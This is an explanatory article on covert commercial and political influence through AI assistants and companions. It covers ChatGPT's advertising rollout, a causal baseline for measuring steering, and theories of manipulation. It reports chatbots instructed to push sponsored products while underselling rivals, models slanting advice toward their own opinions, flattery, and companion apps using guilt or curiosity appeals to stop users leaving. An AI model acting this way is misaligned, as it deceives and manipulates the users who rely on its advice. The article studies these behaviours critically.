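# Covert Commercial and Political Influence Through AI Assistants and Companions

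## How advertising came to AI assistants and companions

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot, that people use for information, advice and everyday tasks. An AI companion is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users ask assistants and companions questions that they might otherwise ask a salesperson, a doctor or a friend, so sellers and political campaigners have an interest in influencing the replies. Since 2023, several of the companies that run these systems have sold advertising around the replies. Researchers have begun to study the effects of advertising inside the replies, where users may not recognise it.

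### How an assistant produces an answer

AI assistants and companions are both built on a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece by computing what is likely to come next, given all the text supplied to it. That text normally begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see, followed by the conversation so far. Many services add stored memory (notes about the user from earlier chats) and pages that the system retrieves from the web or a product database while it prepares the reply. The model processes all of this together and produces one continuous answer, usually with little sign of which part shaped which sentence.

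Different parties control different parts of an assistant. The provider, the company that makes the model or runs the consumer service, trains the model and writes the system prompt for its own app. An operator is a business that builds its own service on a provider's model, such as a bank's help desk or a companion app, and writes the system prompt for that service. Whoever runs the service decides how memory works, though users can often inspect or delete what it holds. Publishers control the contents of retrieved pages, so a retailer can put text in front of the model without dealing with the provider. A sponsor, the party whose commercial or political interest the influence serves, could in principle work through any of these inputs.

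AI assistants and companions can carry two kinds of advertising. A separated ad is a labelled ad outside the generated answer, such as a product card underneath it, so a company can run one without changing what the model writes. A woven ad is promotion written into the answer itself, with or without a label. For example, a model asked for a soup recipe might name a particular brand of stock because the brand has paid for the mention.

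### The first ads in chatbots

Microsoft was early to put search ads into a chatbot, Bing Chat, which it later renamed Copilot. In May 2023 it announced an advertising interface for AI chat tools. *From chatbots to adbots*, a November 2024 survey by the British campaign group Privacy International, also describes Microsoft's plan for an "ad voice" in Copilot that would draw on the whole session, not only the user's latest message. Google announced in October 2024 that it would run ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. That same year Perplexity, an AI search service, began experimenting with sponsored follow-up questions, in which a brand pays for one of the suggested questions that accompany an answer.

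OpenAI was then still saying it had no interest in putting ads in ChatGPT. Privacy International advised readers to be sceptical, since Google's search results, Facebook and Instagram had all started without ads. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) sets that remark beside internal projections, obtained by the news site The Information, of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. In December 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's advertising project under a "code red" directive that moved staff to improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Six weeks later the company announced that ChatGPT would carry ads.

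### ChatGPT

OpenAI published five principles with that announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It said advertising would serve its mission of wider access, and promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them user data. It also said users could turn off personalisation and would always have some way to avoid ads. It promised to put user trust ahead of revenue and not to optimise for time spent in the app. The remaining principle, "answer independence", matters most for covert influence. OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

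OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, as it announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The test started with logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Subscribers to more expensive plans see no ads. Free users can also opt out of ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. OpenAI says it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, based on either the age on the account or a prediction from behaviour.

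OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's replies and selects them with a system separate from the one that writes the replies. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (numerical representations of its content), then looks for ads with similar representations. A language model trained for the purpose also interprets the chat and nominates candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes it as a custom model that works out what a user wants over several turns. Advertisers can supply "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product would be relevant. Eligible ads then compete in what OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction.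 An advertiser's chance of winning depends on its bid and on how well the ad fits, and the winner pays roughly what it needed to beat the runner-up. The guide recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

Even with personalisation off, the system uses the current conversation and basic context, such as general location and language, to choose ads. With it on, the system may also use past chats, stored memory and the user's earlier reactions to ads. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not users' chats.

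Under "answer independence", the ad system still reads the conversation, but the model that answers receives nothing about the ads on the screen unless the user presses a button to ask about one. OpenAI also says that advertisers, who can buy space beside an answer, cannot shape, rank or alter the answer itself. This description is OpenAI's own, and users cannot see either system directly.

OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. In May the company opened a self-service tool to US advertisers, and Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported goals of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand followed the American one, and by 11 August ads were also running in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 European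 countries. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported an annualised run rate of $1 billion for advertising, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. That is about $83 million a month, which is a lot for a product less than 200 days old but well below the pace needed to meet the 2026 goal. By 21 October ChatGPT had ads in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

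OpenAI gradually loosened its rules on sensitive subjects. At launch it said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped blocking medical, legal and financial advice by default, according to a changelog entry reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, but the launch post kept its old wording. The help page now excludes "personal health", a narrower category than health. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, allow approved US advertisers to promote products and services including health insurance, dental services, dietary supplements, medical tests, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. They also allow licensed US professionals to advertise legal services, which the August version prohibited. Political advertising is still banned, including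 public service announcements from government bodies.

SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July. It found ads on about 26 per cent of them, and on nearly 29 per cent of those it classed as healthcare. The healthcare figure does not show that OpenAI broke its own rules. As Search Engine Journal points out, SE Ranking did not publish its prompts, and a commercial query about dental insurance is not the personal health conversation that the rules protect. The data also suggest that the ads are not always relevant, since about 14 per cent of them matched their own prompt no better than they matched a random one.

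On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* also announced a test of a new ad format, Sponsored Agents, with selected US advertisers. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, ask it questions and follow a link to the business's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as describing this conversation as "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" and separate from the chat in which the ad appeared. The format does not fit neatly into the division between separated and woven ads. The original answer is unchanged and the new conversation is labelled, so the advertising is not hidden the way a paid mention in a recipe would be. But the user is now reading text generated on a seller's behalf inside ChatGPT, and a label cannot guarantee that people will keep the two conversations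 apart in their minds.

The October changes were more conventional. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format that the company began testing in the United States. Several pictures from one advertiser appear while the user waits for an image to be generated, and they disappear when it is ready. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also given itself the authority to alter advertisers' headlines, resize their images and translate their text to make ads more relevant. By the end of the month, OpenAI was switching on such changes automatically and rolling out a wider ad card on desktop screens, according to Schwartz's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (2026). Automated systems can thus shape an ad's wording as well as its placement, though the ad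 still appears in a labelled box.

### What the other companies promise

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), by Jingyi Qiu and Qiaozhu Mei of the University of Michigan, compares the official documentation of six services as of May 2026. The table summarizes the comparison.

| Service | Commercial content | Company's stated position |
|---|---|---|
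| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Labelled ads below the answer on the Free and Go plans | Ads do not influence answers |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads below the answer, with an "ad voice" that explains their link to the conversation | The whole session, not one message, triggers the ads |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Search and shopping ads above, below and, in eligible markets, within the overview | The existing search-ad auction and ranking signals apply |
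| Meta AI | A shopping mode; no disclosed paid placement in chats | Conversations may help personalise ads across Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No ads | No sponsored links beside chats, no advertiser influence on answers, no unsolicited product placements |

Google places ads closest to the generated text, in some markets within the overview itself, but each ad is still a distinct sponsored unit drawn from ordinary ad campaigns. Meta can use what a person tells Meta AI to target the ads they later see on its other platforms, even if no one has paid for anything in the reply. Anthropic has made the most restrictive commitment, which rules out both separate ads and ads woven into replies, and explicitly excludes product placement.

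In deployed systems, the large providers' documented advertising appears outside the generated answer. Computer scientists have proposed several auctions for inserting sponsored content into generated text, but Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented production system with an open auction of this kind. Most of the evidence about ads within answers therefore comes from experiments in which researchers instruct a model to promote something and measure what happens. These experiments show what a model can do and how people respond, but they cannot show that any particular company inserts such ads.

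The documentation is also limited to what companies have chosen to publish about their own consumer services. Users can learn little from it about the many operators who write their own system prompts on top of a provider's model, any of whom could instruct the model to favour a product without running an ad business.

Companion apps are the largest gap in the evidence, and none appears in Qiu and Mei's comparison. Replika and Character.AI, two of the best known, sell subscriptions but could also have other income, and there is little public evidence on whether sponsors pay for anything a companion says. OpenAI, which sells a general assistant, has the most specific rule on the subject. It withholds ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including exclusive attachment or the displacement of human support, and from conversations in which a user discloses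 grief, loneliness or relationship distress. Many ordinary conversations on a companion app would fall under that exclusion.

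## What makes influence covert

Influence through an assistant or companion is covert when it changes what the system says or does in a sponsor's interest and the user is not in a position to recognise the change. A labelled product card below an answer is not covert, because users can see what it is. An assistant that recommends obsolete software because its training data are old is not exerting covert influence either, since no sponsor is behind the mistake. The sponsor may be an advertiser, a political group, the operator or the provider itself, and it does not need to hack the system. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists advertisers, platform operators and model developers among the parties that can shape an AI agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives.

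Being "not in a position to recognise" something is different from failing to notice it. A user who scrolls past a clear label could have read it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) makes a similar distinction, calling an influence covert when people are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision.

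### What a label can leave hidden

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a hotel in Lisbon, and a hotel chain has paid the assistant's operator. The traveller may not know that anyone is influencing the answer. She may know that someone is, perhaps because the app's terms mention "commercial partners", but not who. Or she may know that the chain has paid, but not what the payment changed. The model might have added one of the chain's hotels to a list it would have given anyway, praised it more than the others, or left out a cheaper one.

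A "Sponsored" label next to the hotel shows her that there is influence and roughly whose it is, but not how it works. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that this gap matters. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was told to push certain books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one. When the researchers also warned people and labelled those books, 55.5 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. Their explanation, which they did not test directly, is that people saw the label but did not recognise the chatbot's arguments as sales talk.

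Participants' later choices fit that explanation. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could change their minds after the researchers explained the experiment. Once they had heard this, the share keeping the book fell by 5 percentage points among people who had seen the labels, about as much as among people who had been persuaded without labels. Those who had seen the labels apparently learned something from the researchers that they had not learned from the labels.

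Some proposed methods would be even harder to see. In *AdSteer*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting the probabilities a model uses to pick each next piece of text, so that an advertisement becomes "a natural part of the response". A reader could not tell which words resulted from the adjustment. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that ordinary sponsorship labels are designed for visible advertisements.

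### Measuring influence against a baseline

To say that a sponsor changed an answer is to say that the answer would otherwise have been different. Qiu and Mei put this into a formula, in which commercial influence is the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

P means "the probability of", and the vertical bar means "given". The outcome the sponsor wants is x, such as the assistant recommending a certain product or the user choosing it. The user's preferences are u, and c is the context, such as the question and the conversation so far. The sponsor's intervention is π, which could be a line in the system prompt, and ∅ means no intervention. The word "do", from the statistics of cause and effect, means that someone deliberately sets the condition instead of observing cases where it happens to hold. This matters because companies may advertise products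 that are already popular. Someone who merely compared sponsored products with unsponsored ones would then credit the sponsor with recommendations that the products were getting anyway.

The second probability is the baseline, meaning what the same system would have done for the same user without the sponsor. The difference between the two is the steering effect. In an invented example, an assistant answers 1,000 questions about running shoes and recommends one brand in 200 of the answers. The brand's maker then pays for an instruction in the system prompt, and the assistant recommends the brand in 320 answers to the same questions. The probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.32, so the steering effect is 12 percentage points.

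The example also shows why individual users are in a poor position to complain. At least 120 of the 320 recommendations appeared because of the instruction, but up to 200 would have appeared without it, and the two kinds may read exactly the same. A user who received one of the 320 cannot tell whether the instruction caused it.

The size of the steering effect also depends on which outcome x stands for. If only a quarter of users buy what the assistant recommends, and nobody else buys the brand, a 12-point effect on recommendations becomes a 3-point effect on purchases. For political influence, x could be the assistant's endorsement of a policy or the user's vote for a candidate. The formula does not measure concealment. A clearly labelled banner could also have a large steering effect, so whether an influence is covert has to be judged separately from how strong it is.

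### From product mentions to preferences

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, according to what the sponsor changes. In the lowest tier, the sponsor changes which product the assistant mentions. An assistant asked to write code for an online shop, for example, might build it around a sponsor's payment service. This kind of influence is the easiest to detect, because an investigator can search answers for the product's name. But a user who notices the name still does not know which product the assistant would have mentioned without the sponsor.

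The second tier is framing. Someone asks why they are always tired, and the answer dwells on vitamin deficiency and says little about how they live, because supplement makers have paid for that emphasis. The answer need not name a brand. A sponsor's sales depend on how often answers point to its type of product, as well as on how often people who want that type choose the sponsor's version. Suppose that 60 per cent of people advised to get a treadmill buy one from the leading manufacturer, and that nobody buys from it without that advice. If the assistant suggests a treadmill to 30 per cent of people who ask about getting fit, 18 per cent buy from that manufacturer. If the manufacturer pays to raise the 30 per cent to 50, 30 per cent buy from it. This is another steering effect of 12 points, but there is no sponsored mention to label. To find it, an investigator has to compare many answers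 with the baseline and look for what is missing as well as what is there.

In the third tier, the sponsor redirects what the user, or an agent working for the user, does next. An agent asked to book a trip might search Expedia but not Booking.com, so it never considers options available only on Booking.com. Its answer can still be accurate and balanced about the options it covers. An investigator would need to know whether the user would have done the same anyway, which can't be determined from the text of the answer.

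The highest tier is shaping preferences over time. For example, an assistant might treat one brand as the standard of quality in dozens of conversations, until the user starts asking for it by name. Each conversation can look normal, and the user will probably think the preference is their own. Detecting this requires following users for months and separating the assistant's effect from that of everything else they saw. There is little direct evidence that any company does this for commercial ends.

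The order is not strict. Qiu and Mei note that a logo in the background of a generated picture may be harder to find than a slanted paragraph. One answer can also combine several tiers. If it names a product, praises its category and suggests where to buy it, only the name is easy to catch.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean offering people reasons that they can think about and evaluate. If a campaign group runs an assistant under its own name that argues for a carbon tax, it is persuading openly, because users know whose assistant it is and can weigh the arguments accordingly. If the group paid for the same arguments to appear in a general-purpose assistant without disclosing it, that would be covert influence, even if every sentence were true.

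Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Such a weakness might be loneliness, or the common tendency to judge a price against the first number one hears. Covert influence as defined above is broader in two ways. It does not have to exploit a weakness, since a plain product mention can be covert. It also depends on what the system says or does, so it can occur even when the user ignores the advice, whereas on their account manipulation succeeds only if it affects the person's decision.

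Not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, says only that manipulation is often covert. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement. One of his examples is a woman who works in online marketing and is about to turn 30. She sees more and more advertisements for baby products and knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks this is manipulation even though it isn't hidden. He also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it. Whether someone was a manipulator would then depend on how alert the victim was, and policymakers might be tempted to train the public to spot manipulation when they should be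 restraining the manipulators.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do, think or feel it. For example, a companion might say, under a clear "Sponsored" label, how hurt it will be if the user doesn't buy an upgrade. On Klenk's account, this is manipulative if whoever designed the appeal cared only whether it would sell. Susser and colleagues would probably say that the attempt to manipulate has failed, because nothing is hidden and people who know they are a target can take that into account.

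Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most theories into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and finds difficulties with each. It also describes a variant of the view that manipulation is hidden influence, in which the intention is hidden but the influence may be obvious. This variant suits AI assistants particularly well, because people who ask an assistant which hotel to book know that the answer will influence them but may be wrong about whose interest it serves. The entry suggests that exaggerating one option's merits probably works best on someone who believes the advice is objective.

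### Bias, flattery and self-preference

A model can steer people without their noticing even when it has no sponsor. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models slant their advice towards their own opinions on disputed questions. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 per cent of the time when the user leaned against the model's opinion, and 16 per cent when the user leaned towards it. When models gave advice, fewer than one reply in five stated a view as the model's own. A user would have trouble recognising this slant, but it is covert influence in the sense used here only if someone arranged it to serve an interest. The paper describes the pattern as trained into each model, "whether deliberate or not". Transcripts alone cannot show whether a slant was deliberate, so an investigator who finds one must still trace its source.

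Flattery can be easier to distinguish from a sponsor's influence because it follows the user's views. A flattering assistant tells a socialist that socialism is sensible and a libertarian that markets are, while a sponsor with a cause wants to move both in the same direction. The two can overlap in companions. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which emotional appeals made when users said goodbye kept them talking to AI companions for longer. If a company designs such appeals to protect its subscription income, it is acting as its own sponsor, and users who mistake the appeals for affection cannot see that. If the habit emerged unintentionally from training because people rated warm replies highly, it is a different kind of flaw.

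A company can also be its own sponsor when it favours its own products. People expect a bank's help desk to recommend the bank's savings account. They would have much less reason to expect a general assistant to quietly prefer its owner's shopping service, so that influence would be covert. Qiu and Mei distinguish this self-preferencing from paid advertising and from steering by outsiders who plant text for the model to find. All three can have the same steering effect, but they match each with a different remedy: disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for self-preferencing, and better security against outsiders.

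### Hard cases

Sometimes the sponsored product is also the best one for the user. If the assistant would have recommended it anyway, the sponsor has changed nothing and there is no influence to object to. If the assistant would have recommended something worse, the sponsor's influence has left the user better off, which makes it less objectionable but still covert. The same instruction would have favoured the product even if it were mediocre, so the recommendation is weaker evidence of quality than it appears to the user. This is close to what Klenk means by carelessness. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven conflicts between a user's interest and a company's. In one, two products are equally good and the sponsored one costs more, so a user steered towards it loses money without getting a better product.

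A product can carry an honest label while the assistant quietly undersells its rivals. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots instructed to persuade added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, a gap of 55 percentage points. They also gave the unsponsored books perfunctory descriptions more often, by 42 points. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book, but the researchers did not assign tactics at random, so they cannot be sure that the tactics caused the choices. Labelling the sponsored books left the chatbots' tactics almost unchanged. The labels were accurate, but much of the influence came from the descriptions of unlabelled books, and that part was covert. The same problem arises when an assistant leaves out a sponsored product's flaw, another of the conflicts that Wu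 and colleagues describe.

In other cases the user knows that the assistant carries paid content but not which sentences a sponsor paid for. That knowledge lets her be more sceptical of the whole answer, but she then discounts the unpaid sentences too, because she cannot tell them apart from the paid ones. The influence remains covert by the test of whether she could easily become aware of it if she tried.

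The hardest case is probably a provider that sincerely holds a political view and trains or instructs its assistant to favour it. Several of the trickery theories of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would excuse this provider, because they define manipulation as offering reasons that the manipulator knows to be bad, and a sincere provider believes its reasons are good. But sincerity doesn't make the influence any less covert, because it doesn't help users who think they are getting a balanced summary to recognise the slant. The provider could make the influence open by saying plainly, where users will see it, which positions the assistant favours. It can still be unclear whether a position serves a political interest. A provider that trains its assistant to say that vaccines are safe may regard this as accuracy, while some users regard it as politics.

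### Whether a baseline has to be neutral

A fundamental objection to this approach is that there is no neutral answer from which a sponsor could depart, because every answer emphasises some things and leaves out others. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to accept it when they hear the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to say one of them first. Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that are meant to improve people's decisions, conclude that because some frame is unavoidable, deliberately choosing one is not manipulative.

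The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another. If a man on his way to a job interview deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, the general jostling does not excuse him. Similarly, an assistant must frame its answers somehow, but that does not entitle anyone to sell the framing.

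The objection doesn't invalidate the measurement either, because the baseline only has to exclude the sponsor's intervention, not be neutral. In the running-shoe example, the assistant may recommend the brand in 200 answers out of 1,000 for poor reasons, such as an abundance of enthusiastic reviews in its training data. Other companies may also have affected the figure by rewriting their websites to influence the model. Whatever produced the baseline, the sponsor's instruction still added 12 points to it.

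A baseline is hard to establish for two reasons. First, models give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording can shift them, so Qiu and Mei regard establishing a reliable baseline as an open problem. Second, it is not always clear what "no intervention" means. When the intervention is a line in a system prompt, someone with access can delete the line and run the questions again. But when a provider has built a preference into the model from the start of training, there may be no version without it. The steering effect can then only be estimated by comparing the model with other systems, which have slants of their own.

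## Why trust in an assistant or companion matters

A person who asks an assistant which mattress to buy usually wants to avoid researching mattresses. If she checked every claim in the answer, she would save little time, so she accepts some of it unchecked. Trust here means relying on advice without checking all of it. A sponsor can use that trust to influence her without having to convince her.

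### What people trust these systems for

People may trust an adviser for competence, impartiality or goodwill. A competent adviser is likely to be right. An impartial one does not change their advice to serve someone else's interest, and one with goodwill cares how things turn out for the person asking. An adviser can have one of these qualities without the others. A surgeon who earns more by operating may be competent but not impartial, and a loving brother may give bad advice about pensions.

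A hidden sponsor undermines an assistant's impartiality but can leave its competence intact, and can even benefit from that competence. A user whose assistant has fixed her spreadsheet and explained her tax form has some reason to trust its advice about mattresses. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, describes a related habit in which users who catch a model's errors in their own field may go on trusting it in fields where they cannot check.

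People also seem to be poor judges of whether a chatbot is impartial. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) summarises a study in which participants rated flattering answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones. They could not tell the two apart and found both equally "neutral". The study was about flattery, not advertising, but it suggests that a user's impression of neutrality is weak evidence that an answer is neutral.

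Goodwill matters most with companions. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that a friend-like AI is neither a moral agent nor a true friend. If so, it has no goodwill to offer, though the company behind it may or may not care about its users. A user who trusts her companion's goodwill is therefore trusting the company's, whether or not she realizes it.

Many people also treat general chatbots as companions. *Digital Companionship* (2025) cites research showing that around a fifth of ChatGPT users turn to it for social and emotional company. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8 per cent of the chatbot users surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using one, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words.

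### Attachment, disclosure and memory

In 1956 Horton and Wohl introduced the term "parasocial" for the one-sided but emotionally charged bonds that audiences form with radio and television personalities. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that an AI system, unlike a television presenter, can talk back. That makes the bond feel mutual. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) cites interview studies in which people formed deep bonds with Replika while knowing it was not human. Reminding users they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to weaken the attachment.

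Attachment could make a sales message harder to refuse, because turning down a friend can feel unkind in a way that turning down a shop assistant does not. Attachment also encourages people to confide, and what they confide is valuable. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the Character.AI app and its users' chat histories, and that the deal depends on transferring those records without asking the users again.

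Memory lets a system act on what it has learned about a user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on companions, warns that remembering personal details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds. Memory could also make advertising more persuasive. If a companion has stored that a user is divorced, sleeps badly and feels worst on Sundays, it could recommend a sponsor's sleep app on a Sunday night, and the recommendation would seem like concern. A political campaign could use memory in the same way. If a user has complained for months about his mother's care home, the companion could bring up one candidate's plans for social care and never mention the other's.

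### The argument against hidden payment

The case against hidden payment can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users take the system to be speaking for them, not for a seller.
2. Payment changes what the system says.
3. Users cannot discount a motive that they cannot see.
4. It is wrong to exploit people's reliance on advice while hiding a fact that would make them rely on it less.
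5. Therefore, hidden payment wrongs users even when the product is good.

The claim that users think the system speaks for them fails where the commercial role is obvious, as with a bank's help desk, and is strongest for companions, whose makers advertise them as friends. Many users do expect commercial motives, because they know that companies run these apps and that free services have to earn money. But a user who is generally suspicious of a company still can't tell whether someone paid for the sentence she is reading. Companies also discourage this suspicion, as OpenAI does when it promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

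Experiments support the claim that payment changes the answer, at least when the model's input shows who is paying. Wu and colleagues found that, 83 per cent of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as its rival. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The models chose a given drug in 35 per cent of responses without an ad for it, and in 47.6 per cent with a clearly labelled one.

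A user can object to a covertly sponsored recommendation even when the product suits her. Suppose a judge takes a bribe from the side that deserved to win. The verdict is correct, but the losing side can still complain, because the judge had agreed to find against them whatever the evidence. Similarly, a user who gets a good mattress has relied on a recommendation that she would have received for a worse one. If the payment would never have changed any answer, however, she can complain only about the secrecy.

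Users need to see the motive behind a recommendation even when they can check the facts. A user can check simple claims about one product, such as a mattress's price and warranty, whoever paid for the mention. But the sponsor may have changed which products the answer includes, and to discover that, she would have to do the search she had asked the assistant to do. She is also unlikely to be on her guard. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report that many of their participants thought the AI had influenced their decisions, but people can recognise that influence without knowing that an advertiser was behind it.

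The strongest objection to the moral premise is that free access has value. Advertising pays for access for people who cannot afford a subscription, and they might reasonably prefer a slightly biased assistant to none. This is a good argument for advertising, but not for hiding it. OpenAI already earns money from labelled ads. If hidden ads earned more and funded a better free service, the company could explain the trade and let users choose. If it keeps the trade secret because users would refuse it, it cannot defend the secrecy by claiming that they accepted it.

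The argument does not show that providers should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, as lawyers owe their clients. It also does not settle how serious the wrong is, which depends on what is at stake. A hidden payment to recommend a brand of stock in a soup recipe is a small wrong, unlike a hidden payment to recommend an antidepressant.

### The fake friend dilemma

Erickson (2025) discusses cases like the antidepressant example in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*. He defines the "fake friend dilemma" as a situation in which users think a conversational agent is acting in their best interest when it has other goals. To illustrate it, he invented a user with symptoms of depression and prompted ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to produce the replies an advertiser might want.

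The examples become more harmful. In the mildest, a one-line banner for Serta mattresses follows an ordinary answer about well-being. In the next, the answer itself recommends a "refreshing Pepsi". The third suggests the antidepressant Lexapro. The drug might help the user, but the suggestion would be an advertisement that looks like medical advice. The worst recommends Grey Goose vodka as a quick boost. In a separate example about memory, ChatGPT refers to Pepsi as the user's favourite soft drink, and a reader cannot tell whether the mention is meant to be thoughtful or to sell something.

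Erickson says he engineered these outputs and does not claim they occur naturally. They show that a model can write such advertisements fluently, but not that a company would run them or that a depressed person would act on them. His argument relies on the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research that people become more sceptical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. An advertisement that reads like ordinary advice avoids that scepticism. Erickson concludes that disclosure is vital and that some products, such as addictive ones, need limits on where they can appear. If companies cannot technically separate advertising from ordinary recommendations, he thinks that may be a reason to keep advertising out of answers altogether.

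OpenAI has since introduced advertising, but its ads look more like the mattress banner example than the vodka one. Erickson's follow-up, *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026), extends the idea beyond shopping to political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

### Emotional appeals at the moment of leaving

There is better evidence that companion apps use emotional appeals to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving, 200 times for each app. Two researchers then judged whether each final reply was emotionally manipulative.

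| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints about something the user would miss, and role-played physical restraint. They came after only four exchanges, so the apps were not responding to a long relationship. The test does not show whether the companies wanted these replies or the models learned them in training. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can work without such replies.

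The researchers then measured whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. People who got a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. A needier appeal, which began "I exist solely for you, remember?", kept people for 42 seconds.

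Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other appeals. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43 per cent they answered politely, and some people reassured the chatbot.

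Someone who feels obliged to be polite to a chatbot might also find it hard to refuse when it suggests a purchase. But the experiments measured how long people stayed in the conversation, not what they bought, and they give only limited support to the idea that attachment makes people vulnerable. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so appeals to curiosity may work without a relationship. The experiments could not test whether appeals to guilt depend on one, because nobody in them had known the chatbot long enough.

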